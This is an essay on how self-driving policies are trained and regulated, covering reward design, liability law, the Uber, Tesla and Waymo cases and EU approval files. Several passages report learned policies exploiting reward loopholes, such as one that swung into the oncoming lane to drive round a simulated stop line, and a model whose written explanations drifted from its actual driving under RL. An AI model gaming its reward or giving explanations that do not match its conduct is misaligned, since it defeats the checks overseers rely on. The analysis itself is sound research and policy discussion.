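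Some developers train driving policies without human driving data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a single policy trained by controlling every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in simulated towns over 1.6 billion km. Its reward covers reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, with penalties for running red lights and for harsh acceleration. Each simulated road user gets its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as inputs, so some behave cautiously and others tend to run red lights. A developer can change these inputs later without retraining the policy, so approval of such a policy would mean little unless it also fixed them.

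In preference learning, people compare pairs of drives, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward. A common formula is

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards the second network learns to give the two drives. The choice of raters matters a great deal. Suppose 70% of passengers but only 20% of cyclists prefer a prompt close pass to waiting. A panel of nine passengers for every cyclist prefers the close pass by 65% to 35%, while an evenly divided panel prefers waiting by 55% to 45%. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists feedback from "riders and communities" among the signals the company uses to find driving that needs improvement, but does not explain how Waymo balances the two.

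Waymo discloses less about its objective than NVIDIA or Apple. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driver in simulation with rewards and penalties, but names none of them. Waymo uses a separate model, the Critic, to find poor driving, from unsafe or unlawful behaviour to uncomfortable braking.

### The other people in the simulator

A policy also learns from how simulated people respond to it. If those people always jump back, it can learn that driving on is safe. Apple's simulated pedestrians are controlled by the same policy as the cars, and most have some incentive to avoid a collision. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in CARLA, a public driving simulator with its own pedestrians, a fifth of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car's evasive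 manoeuvre. The researchers treat these cases as a limitation of the test, which may be fair, but a young child chasing a ball into the road doesn't react either.

*SHRED* (2026) points out that Apple's simulated road users all share the same simplified vehicle physics, and instead trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with separate movements and rewards. The separate rewards give a developer another way to set priorities, because cars learn to leave more room when trained among cyclists with a weak incentive to protect themselves than among cyclists who always give way.

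Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Apple's approach with the aim of driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and published their reward in full. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. Hitting another vehicle costs

C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and C varies between 0 and 1 in training. At C = 1, the value they used for testing, a collision at 50 km/h costs about 2.4. That is as much as ten waypoints are worth, or roughly 48 seconds of driving, although the policy also loses all later rewards because the drive ends. The penalty depends on the vehicle's own speed and not on what it hits, so a bicycle costs the same as a bus.

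The published list of reward terms has no separate penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The perception software on the Tartu team's car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policy has to infer which objects are pedestrians from their size and speed. A legal duty to take special care around pedestrians would be hard to build into that reward without first changing the perception software.

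### The crash rates that rewards accept

Researchers found serious flaws in earlier driving rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. They devised eight sanity checks. A reward is faulty if it

- encourages a habit, such as staying in the middle of the lane, without safeguards against distorting the real goal;
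- ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone;
- tolerates too much risk;
- contains a loophole that the policy can learn.

The other four checks are for warning signs: an outcome the reward leaves out, an outcome it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the training problem.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the weights until the policy drove acceptably.

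To check the ranking of drives, Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine rewards allowed the comparison, and seven gave the crash the higher score. To check risk tolerance, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for those drivers. (One of the nine was for a racing game, which they did not hold to real-world standards.)

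The same check works on a newer reward. Li and Okhrin give 25 points for arriving, besides the deductions for crashes described earlier. Under their formulas a parked car scores zero. If only these final points count, driving and staying parked tie when

q = 25 / (25 + P)

where q is the share of trips that end in a crash and P is the penalty.

| Penalty for a crash | Share of trips that may end in a crash before staying parked scores better |
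|---|---|
| 10 (hitting a vehicle) | 71% |
| 15 (hitting a pedestrian or cyclist) | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 2.5 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A policy trained on this reward would still avoid crashes where it could, since a crash forfeits the 25 points. But the reward alone gives very little weight to a cyclist's life, so the caution has to come from Li and Okhrin's separate limit on risk.

Crash penalties are small because a beginner policy crashes constantly, and with a penalty of 2.5 million it would soon learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A regulator who asks for "the reward" should therefore ask for both the final reward and the schedule for raising the penalty.

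Progress since then has been uneven. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general framework for validating driving rewards, apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) added graded risk to the reward, which cut the collision rate in dense simulated traffic from about 62% to 38.8%, still far too high for a road. *CLEAR* (2026) multiplies progress along the route by penalty factors and then subtracts a further penalty. Because of the multiplication, breaking a rule lowers the reward more when the vehicle is making fast progress than when it is creeping forward, so the reward has no fixed trade-off between progress and rule-breaking.

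### Why the reward doesn't settle the behaviour

A good reward still does not guarantee good driving in unfamiliar situations. Training improves the policy's score in the situations it covers, where many policies can score equally well. Suppose every cyclist in training rides near the kerb. A policy that keeps away from cyclists earns the same reward as one that moves away from the kerb whenever something narrow is ahead. When a cyclist moves to the middle of the road to turn, the second policy steers towards her. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the policy has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

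Sisask and colleagues' results show that the same or similar rewards can produce very different driving. They trained two kinds of network on the same reward, and on one set of CARLA routes the first hit other vehicles at roughly eight times the rate of the second. Both ran red lights far more often than Apple's policy, even though Apple's reward for traffic lights was, as far as the researchers could tell, very similar.

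About 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected came from a difference in definitions. Their training penalised a car for crossing the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that crosses before the light turns red but has not fully entered the junction when it does. In the other 16%, the car avoided the training penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the simulated stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This training would still have complied with a law that required developers to penalise red-light running in training.

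A policy trained without a collision penalty isn't necessarily dangerous. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the penalty and relied on a reward that draws on a vision-language model's understanding of the scene. The resulting policy had fewer extreme collisions than the other methods in the comparison.

A model's written explanations are also weak evidence of its priorities. When NVIDIA's researchers rewarded only the quality of the explanations, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the agreement between explanation and driving fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, scored 33.7 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect after reinforcement learning than before. It names the reward for agreement as a probable cause, but this was not checked by retraining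 the model.

### A second system that can say no

Many of the rules from the previous sections could apply to a safety layer, a separate system that checks each trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Waymo's layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law. PlusAI, which develops automated lorries, has its learned planner generate several candidate trajectories and screens them for collisions before the lorry follows one (PlusAI, 2026).

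A legislator could require such a layer to enforce 1.5 m of clearance from cyclists, or a safe following distance calculated from fixed assumptions about braking. An authority could test the layer separately by feeding it bad trajectories and counting how many it lets through, and could repeat the test whenever the main network is retrained.

The layer can only reject candidate paths, so a clearance rule would still leave the learned policy to choose between waiting behind the cyclist and crossing the centre line. If the layer rejects every path, the vehicle needs a fallback, but braking hard in front of a tailgating lorry moves the danger to the occupants. Waymo says its layer acts when a path "risks a collision". Every path carries some risk, so the layer must have a threshold, which Waymo does not give. The layer is itself partly AI, so the problem of binding learned behaviour with rules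 remains on a smaller scale.

Requiring a safety layer would also affect how developers design the main system. Waymo's network produces an explicit list of objects and a map of the road alongside its internal representations, which Waymo says makes validation possible. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such list, so its developer would need a second perception system to supply the safety layer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's argument that single end-to-end systems are riskier because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in rules that fit its design, but an independent check is sensible for any system whose behaviour in new situations is hard to predict.

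### Rules on training data

Changing the training data can change how well a driving model protects people. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of two models in scenes where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle. The models avoided a collision in only 26.1% and 39.0% of the scenes. After five rounds of further training aimed at their failures, they avoided one in 57.9% and 76.5%, and unnecessary braking in matching scenes without the hazard stayed at or below 1.3%. On a full-size vehicle, the better model passed safely four times out of five, compared with once before the extra training. A regulator could list such situations and require developers to train for them. It would still have to test the result, because even the improved model hit the simulated pedestrian nearly a quarter of the time.

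Draft British Principle 10 comes closest to a rule on human driving data. It requires designers to take account of the territory where a vehicle will operate. The requirement described earlier, for data from unimpaired, law-abiding drivers, applies when anyone judges a vehicle's safety against human drivers or using data derived from them. The data should also come from comparable places. The principle most naturally covers evidence of safety, not the recordings that a developer trains on. If the UK government also means training data, it should state that in the final version.

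Extending the principle to training would help with imitation, since a network shouldn't learn from drunk or speeding drivers. But it would have no effect on a policy like Apple's, which doesn't learn from human drivers, and only a limited effect on Waymo, whose driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual driving data. It would also leave in some bad examples, since a sober driver who breaks no law can still pass a cyclist too closely. And a strict filter would remove some good examples, such as a driver who crosses a solid line to keep clear of a child.

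The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates training data, but it reaches vehicles only indirectly. Article 10 requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. However, Article 2(2) exempts products under certain older laws, including those on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety, from most of the Act, so Article 10 does not bind carmakers directly. Instead, the Act amended those laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

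This could still matter, because the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is an implementing measure under the law on general vehicle safety. When the Commission next revises that regulation, it could add a data requirement, such as including enough wheelchair users and enough cyclists at night in training. The wording "take into account" leaves the Commission free to do much less, and Article 10 does not prescribe a reward. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models may apply to the supplier of a language model inside the car, but they do not cover how the car weighs people's safety.

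The UN vehicle forum is still working out what to ask about AI. The proposal for its AI working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, said that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety functions. The group has drafted definitions, a list of uses and guiding questions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum extended the group's mandate by a year and that the group's formal document is due in June 2027. The document will be a reference for authorities and won't bind manufacturers.

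### Regulating training or only behaviour

The UK government bases its principles on behaviour that an examiner can test, and considers explainability better dealt with elsewhere. One advantage is that the same requirement applies to a hand-written planner and a neural network, so the law doesn't favour one technology or go out of date when developers change methods. Testing behaviour also addresses what hurts people on the road, whatever the developer intended. Relying on the reward instead can give false reassurance, since Sisask and colleagues' policy drove round a red light under a reward that penalised running it.

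Tests sample too few situations to reliably catch rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous move in one of every 10,000 encounters with cyclists. A programme of 1,000 staged encounters would have about a 90% chance of missing it. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each pass ten cyclists a day would make that move about 100 times a day. A developer who knows the test scenes can also train for them, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how the policy will behave in other scenes.

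Examiners can find some of these gaps easily by reading training records. The Tartu team's paper states in one sentence that the policy can't tell directly which objects are pedestrians, a limitation an examiner might need hundreds of staged encounters to suspect. It is just as easy to spot a data inventory with no wheelchair users, or a preference panel made up entirely of passengers.

A sensible law would put its binding limits on behaviour and on the safety layer, where an authority can measure compliance. For training, it would require disclosure of the reward and its weights, the data filters, the simulated road users and the raters. It could also set a few conditions that any defensible reward meets, such as scoring a crash below staying parked, or never penalising a collision with a pedestrian less than one with a car at the same speed. Prescribing exact weights would achieve little,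 because training with the same weights can produce systems that drive differently.

These duties would have to apply again whenever a developer retrains the network, because training that fixes one fault can change how the vehicle drives in other situations. Waymo retrains continually on driving that its Critic has flagged. If a new version brakes more smoothly for passengers, the authority should also ask whether it passes cyclists more closely.

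## Why might a developer build a different objective, and does liability correct it?

A developer has commercial reasons to choose a different reward, or different weights, from those an authority would choose. Its revenue comes from buyers and passengers, so it has more reason to serve their interests than those of a cyclist the vehicle overtakes. Passengers also notice needless stops but rarely learn how much room the car left someone outside.

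Caution also costs money. A robotaxi that carries passengers all day on 15-minute trips completes about 6% fewer trips if more patient driving adds a minute to each. Braking hard for a plastic bag annoys passengers, who may book with another company next time. When driving faster or more smoothly leads to an injury outside the vehicle, the victim, their family and the health service may bear much of the loss.

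Serious crashes are bad for business too. After one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It restarted on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Fear of such a setback gives developers a strong reason to prevent crashes that make the news, but less reason to avoid passing cyclists slightly too closely.

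In 2016 a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first, and he seemed to be stating the commercial choice openly. Daimler, then the parent company, soon corrected him, saying that it had made no decision in favour of occupants and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. Both statements concerned rare dilemmas, and neither disclosed how the company's software trades a passenger's time or comfort against a cyclist's risk.

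### Would people buy a car that might sacrifice them?

Bonnefon and colleagues studied the conflict between the interests of buyers and those of everyone else in six online surveys between June and November 2015. They asked 1,928 US residents, who were paid 25 cents each, about cars that could save pedestrians by killing their own passengers.

| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
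| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians saved | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member rides with you? | Median of 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
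| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average support stayed below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you consider buying the car with or without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without it |

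People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but still preferred to own one that would not. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary, but that a mandate could put buyers off and delay a technology that prevents ordinary crashes. That delay could kill more people than the mandate saves.

This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose automated cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year once most people used them, and a rule for dilemmas would prevent another 20. If the rule delayed widespread use by one year, it would take 500 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused. A rule on ordinary driving might prevent 1,000 deaths a year and so make up for the same delay in ten years. It would probably also cause less delay, because a requirement such as giving cyclists more room wouldn't make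 buyers think about their own deaths.

The survey answers about buying a car are weak evidence of what people would do, because nobody spent any money and the scenarios made the passenger's death certain. Suppose a driver's yearly risk of dying in a crash is 100 in a million, and an automated car would halve that risk but add a one in a million chance of sacrificing its owner. The owner's risk would fall to 51 in a million, so even a selfish buyer should want the car. But buyers may not reason this way, and Bonnefon and colleagues expect such vivid cases to influence decisions disproportionately.

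Studies 3, 4 and 6 used different questions and all found reluctance to buy, so the result doesn't depend on one question. However, all six samples came from the same online marketplace within six months. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the large gap in study 6 reflects opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles without telling passengers what weights its software uses. This suggests that many people will ride without knowing the weights, but not that they would accept a published rule to sacrifice passengers.

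The surveys also tested a stronger rule than the one in European law, which bans putting occupants before outsiders but doesn't require a car to kill its only passenger to save one pedestrian. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice in that case. Legislators therefore can't use the drop from 59 to 21 to predict how buyers would respond to such a ban.

### Uber's one-second pause

Official records of the 2018 Uber crash show a deliberate trade-off, as well as several faults that gained Uber nothing. A test vehicle was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she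 would cross the car's path. The design also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The delay in braking, however, was a design choice. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

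Uber had also limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If the car could still avoid a crash within those limits after the pause, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The jerk limit mattered as well as the pause. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once under this limit would have cut the impact speed only to 30 to 35 mph. Under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been 20 to 25 mph.

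Streetsblog LA (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee explaining that more cautious software brakes needlessly more often, which makes the ride less comfortable for passengers. Comfort may have influenced Uber's choice, but the test cars carried no passengers at the time, and false braking is also a safety problem. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false braking. Uber's mistake was to prevent false alarms by relying on a human operator to protect a pedestrian, without alerting the operator when the pause began. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

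Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking as well. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

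After the crash, Uber's engineers solved the interference problem, left Volvo's braking on, and removed the pause. They reported no increase in false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 mph. At those speeds, at least, Uber could have protected pedestrians better with little downside.

### Tesla's rolling stops and faster profiles

Tesla's rolling stop was more clearly a deliberate choice. From October 2020, a setting in the beta version of its Full Self-Driving system let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, although traffic law requires a full stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes this as designed behaviour. The car could do this only if the driver had enabled the setting, visibility was sufficient, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

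These conditions removed much of the danger, and Tesla knew of no crashes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there were "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But the conditions protected only people the cameras had detected. A full stop gives the car more time to detect someone it has missed. The driver saved a second or two, while any extra risk fell mainly on undetected pedestrians and cyclists.

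Tesla met the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to disable the "rolling stop" function in 53,822 cars. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* tells customers that the company issued the recall "proactively". The dates and the lack of reported injuries suggest that pressure from the regulator mattered more than any threat of damages.

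A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the beta software because the software could behave unsafely at junctions and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). One example in the recall was driving straight on from a turn-only lane. This looks like a fault, because no customer would want a car to do it.

NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation that mostly concerns similar behaviour. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes.

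Tesla advertises the trade-off in its faster speed profiles. When NHTSA asked about Mad Max, it also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions in December 2025. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect to cover red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, but does not name speeding or the speed profiles. By spring 2026, NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the traffic violations, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

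European authorities have objected more directly to speeding. Tesla doesn't offer its US profiles in Europe, but it offers a setting that lets the car exceed the limit. The Next Web's *Tesla's FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism* (2026) reports that an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency was "quite surprised" to learn about this setting. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) found emails among regulators in five countries that raised concerns about speeding, icy roads and phone use. In June, a spokesperson for Sweden's road administration expected the country to vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, but the agency that casts the vote was still deciding (Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026)).

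Making the driver responsible weakens Tesla's incentive to limit speed. Tesla sells the faster ride, the driver risks the fine, and other road users face a more severe impact in a crash. A robotaxi passenger can't take that responsibility. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was considering a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in active school zones. If the claim is true, the cars may be misreading the signs, or reading them correctly and exceeding the limit anyway. Both would pose the same danger to a child crossing the road, but they would need different remedies.

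### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

Waymo also had commercial reasons for changing how its cars drive. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company had made them more assertive, partly so they could cope with busy San Francisco streets as it expanded. Driving too timidly can cause problems, such as when a car that never takes its turn blocks a junction or provokes other drivers into overtaking. But a car that pulls out into smaller gaps gives the people behind it less time to react.

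In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year. The behaviour is more likely to be a fault than a deliberate choice, because Waymo had no reason to want it and changed the software. From outside, though, it looks like a very bad trade-off, because passing a school bus saves a few seconds and endangers children.

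The assertive driving and the school-bus incidents came to light in the same year, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. To find out, an investigator could run the software from before the change through the same encounters with school buses.

### What a developer would have to pay

Legislators could let developers choose their weights and make them pay for the harm that results. In theory, this would give developers a reason to choose well without requiring a regulator to understand the software.

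In a hypothetical example, making robotaxis wait behind cyclists more often would cost their developer $4 million a year in lost fares and prevent one cyclist's death a year. If the loss from that death is valued at $10 million, waiting is worthwhile for society. It is worthwhile for the developer only if not waiting would cost it more than $4 million a year in damages.

| Legal situation | Expected damages if the cars don't wait | Does waiting pay? |
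|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, with every loss paid in full | $10 million | Yes |
| Negligence, and the court finds that the cars should have waited | $10 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, with awards of $6 million and half of claims succeeding | $3 million | No |
| Negligence, with full awards but only one claimant in five able to prove it | $2 million | No |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its vehicles cause, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A court can decide this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Here, waiting would cost $4 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm, so failing to wait would be negligent.

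Negligence and strict liability differ once the cars do wait. Some crashes will still happen, and under negligence a careful developer would owe the victims nothing. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay them, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no court has considered.

Product liability applies to defective products, and the test for a defect varies by jurisdiction. Many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer, reasonable alternative design. This test resembles negligence because the claimant has to show what the software should have done. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

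Liability also implies a value for λ, the extra risk a controller accepts to save one second:

most profitable λ = value of a second to the developer ÷ damages it expects to pay per unit of harm

If a second is worth one cent and the developer expects to pay $10 million for each death, the most profitable λ is one billionth of a death per second. If it expects to pay only $3 million, as in the fourth row of the table, the most profitable λ is more than three times as high. Lower damages therefore make it profitable to build a vehicle that takes more risks with other people's lives.

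### Why damages can fall short

Damages for a death often depend on the victim's earnings and dependants. If a court would award $8 million for the death of a surgeon with three children and $1 million for that of a retired man who lived alone, a developer that wanted only to minimise its payments would treat the risk to the surgeon as eight times as important. Cars can't detect income, but a company might find that slower driving saves it money in rich districts but not in poor ones. The European ban on weighting personal characteristics might not prevent this, because it applies to emergencies.

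Victims may also be unable to show that a design choice caused their injuries. Suppose a fleet injures 100 cyclists a year, and a design change that makes its vehicles pass cyclists more closely raises the number to 110. Each of the 110 has about a 9% chance of having been hurt because of the change. If the court requires each victim to prove that the change more likely than not caused their injury, all 110 claims based on the change could fail, even though it injured ten people.

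A rule that makes someone pay whenever the vehicle injures a person avoids this problem. German law, for example, makes a vehicle's keeper strictly liable, up to a maximum amount, and requires insurance. But the keeper's insurer then pays for injuries caused by software the manufacturer chose. If the ten extra injuries cost $500,000 each and the fleet has 100,000 cars, the change adds $50 a year to each car's insurance, which many owners would gladly pay for faster trips.

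Some economists would accept this result if the owners valued the time saved at more than the full cost of the injuries. A cyclist could still reasonably object to being injured so that strangers can arrive sooner, even with compensation. This is the main reason liability can't fully replace a mandated objective. Liability puts a price on risk, but a mandate can limit how much risk a vehicle imposes on someone, even if its owner is willing to pay to impose more.

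Insurance can still help if insurers charge more for software that injures more people, or recover what they pay out from whoever designed it. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate the victim first, after which it can claim against the manufacturer. This spares an injured pedestrian a long technical lawsuit, but the manufacturer pays only if the insurer pursues that claim.

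### Redesigning liability

Liability works differently when two automated vehicles collide. Suppose the people in each vehicle suffer a loss of 5. Under ordinary strict liability, each side pays the other 5 and receives 5. Each therefore bears only 5 of the total loss of 10, so neither has enough reason to prevent the collision.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed a solution in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), under which each side would remain strictly liable but pay damages to the state. If each side lost 5 in a collision, each would bear its own loss and pay another 5, for the full 10. People would rely on their own insurance for compensation. The proposal suits a future of mostly automated vehicles, but it is less attractive for pedestrians, who suffer nearly all the harm in a collision with a car and would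 also need their own insurance.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models how liability affects manufacturers and human drivers while automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. In the model, a lawmaker sets the liability rule, a manufacturer then decides how safe to make its vehicles, and human drivers decide how much care to take. The simulations show that human drivers may become less careful when they believe the roads have become safer, which economists call moral hazard. Always holding the automated vehicle liable could encourage this, so the lawmaker has to consider how a rule affects drivers as well as the manufacturer. These results come from numerical examples and don't predict how large the effect would be on real roads.

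Making the manufacturer pay also raises the question of whether it intended the harm. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) examines how tort and criminal law apply to crash-optimisation algorithms, which determine whom or what a vehicle hits. Gurney expects society to want the vehicle to minimise harm in an unavoidable crash, regardless of who is at fault. But if software steers towards one person to spare several, that person's family has evidence of a decision, which they would not have against a startled human driver. A developer worried about such evidence may prefer to program the car only to brake, even where swerving would do less harm. A law that specified which choices are acceptable would reduce this worry.

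### A Miami verdict and a new European law

American juries can make up for low or rare damages by adding punitive damages. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, ran through a junction while the driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla said it would appeal.

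Tesla's total damages in the Miami case were nearly six times its share of the compensation. If only one in six comparable victims received damages, a multiple of six would restore the incentive lost through the five unpaid claims. Jurors don't usually make this calculation, and a developer can't work out from one large verdict how much room to leave a cyclist. The case also concerned a system that relied on an inattentive driver, not how software weighed anyone's safety.

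After the Uber crash, the company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The public learned about the one-second pause from crash investigators, not from a trial.

The European Union has made such evidence easier to obtain. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows injured bystanders, as well as buyers, to claim. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

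The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An injured pedestrian who showed that the software ranked people outside the vehicle below its occupants could therefore cite the European ban on such ranking in a claim for damages. The mandate and liability would then reinforce each other, because the mandate defines what counts as unsafe and the prospect of damages gives victims a reason to look for a breach.

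The directive also helps claimants prove causation. If a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If a court found the closer passes defective, this presumption could help all 110 cyclists in the example to claim. The manufacturer might then pay for 110 injuries when its change had caused ten, unless it could rebut the presumption. This would give it a strong reason to leave cyclists more room.

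Claimants still have to find the breach. If the vehicle uses a learned policy, a court order may get them only training records and test results, which might not show how the vehicle ranks people's safety.

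## Can an approval authority tell what a vehicle optimises?

An approval authority can demand evidence from the manufacturer and test the vehicle on a track before it goes on sale, whereas an injured pedestrian's lawyers can obtain the manufacturer's records only after a crash. From the evidence and the tests, the authority can estimate how much risk the vehicle imposes on a cyclist to save a few seconds. Working out why the vehicle makes that trade-off is much harder, and the European rules don't expressly require the manufacturer to explain it.

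### What goes into the file

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer documents its system in three parts. The application form contains brief information and becomes part of the approval. The manufacturer also gives the authority a longer formal package, which the authority must keep available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the confidential analysis but must open it for inspection, for example at its engineering offices.

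None of the three has an entry for cost terms, weights or rewards, though several entries cover closely related information. The manufacturer must list every variable the system senses and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. It must also explain the "control strategies" and include a "characterisation of decision-making" in an outline of the system. The confidential analysis must cover how the system decides what to do around other road users.

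An authority that wanted the weights could argue that they are needed to describe properly how the distance to a cyclist affects the vehicle's behaviour. The manufacturer could answer that "the vehicle slows down or moves over as the gap shrinks" is also a description, and that the regulation calls for brief documentation.

The application form in the European Commission's 2021 draft had a line for control strategies, but the final form does not. Another line, on how the manufacturer determines the system's "logic", reveals less about what a vehicle optimises than its wording suggests. When CITA, the inspection body, asked what "logic" meant, the Commission's Joint Research Centre replied that the entry should describe the hardware supporting the logic and how it might fail.

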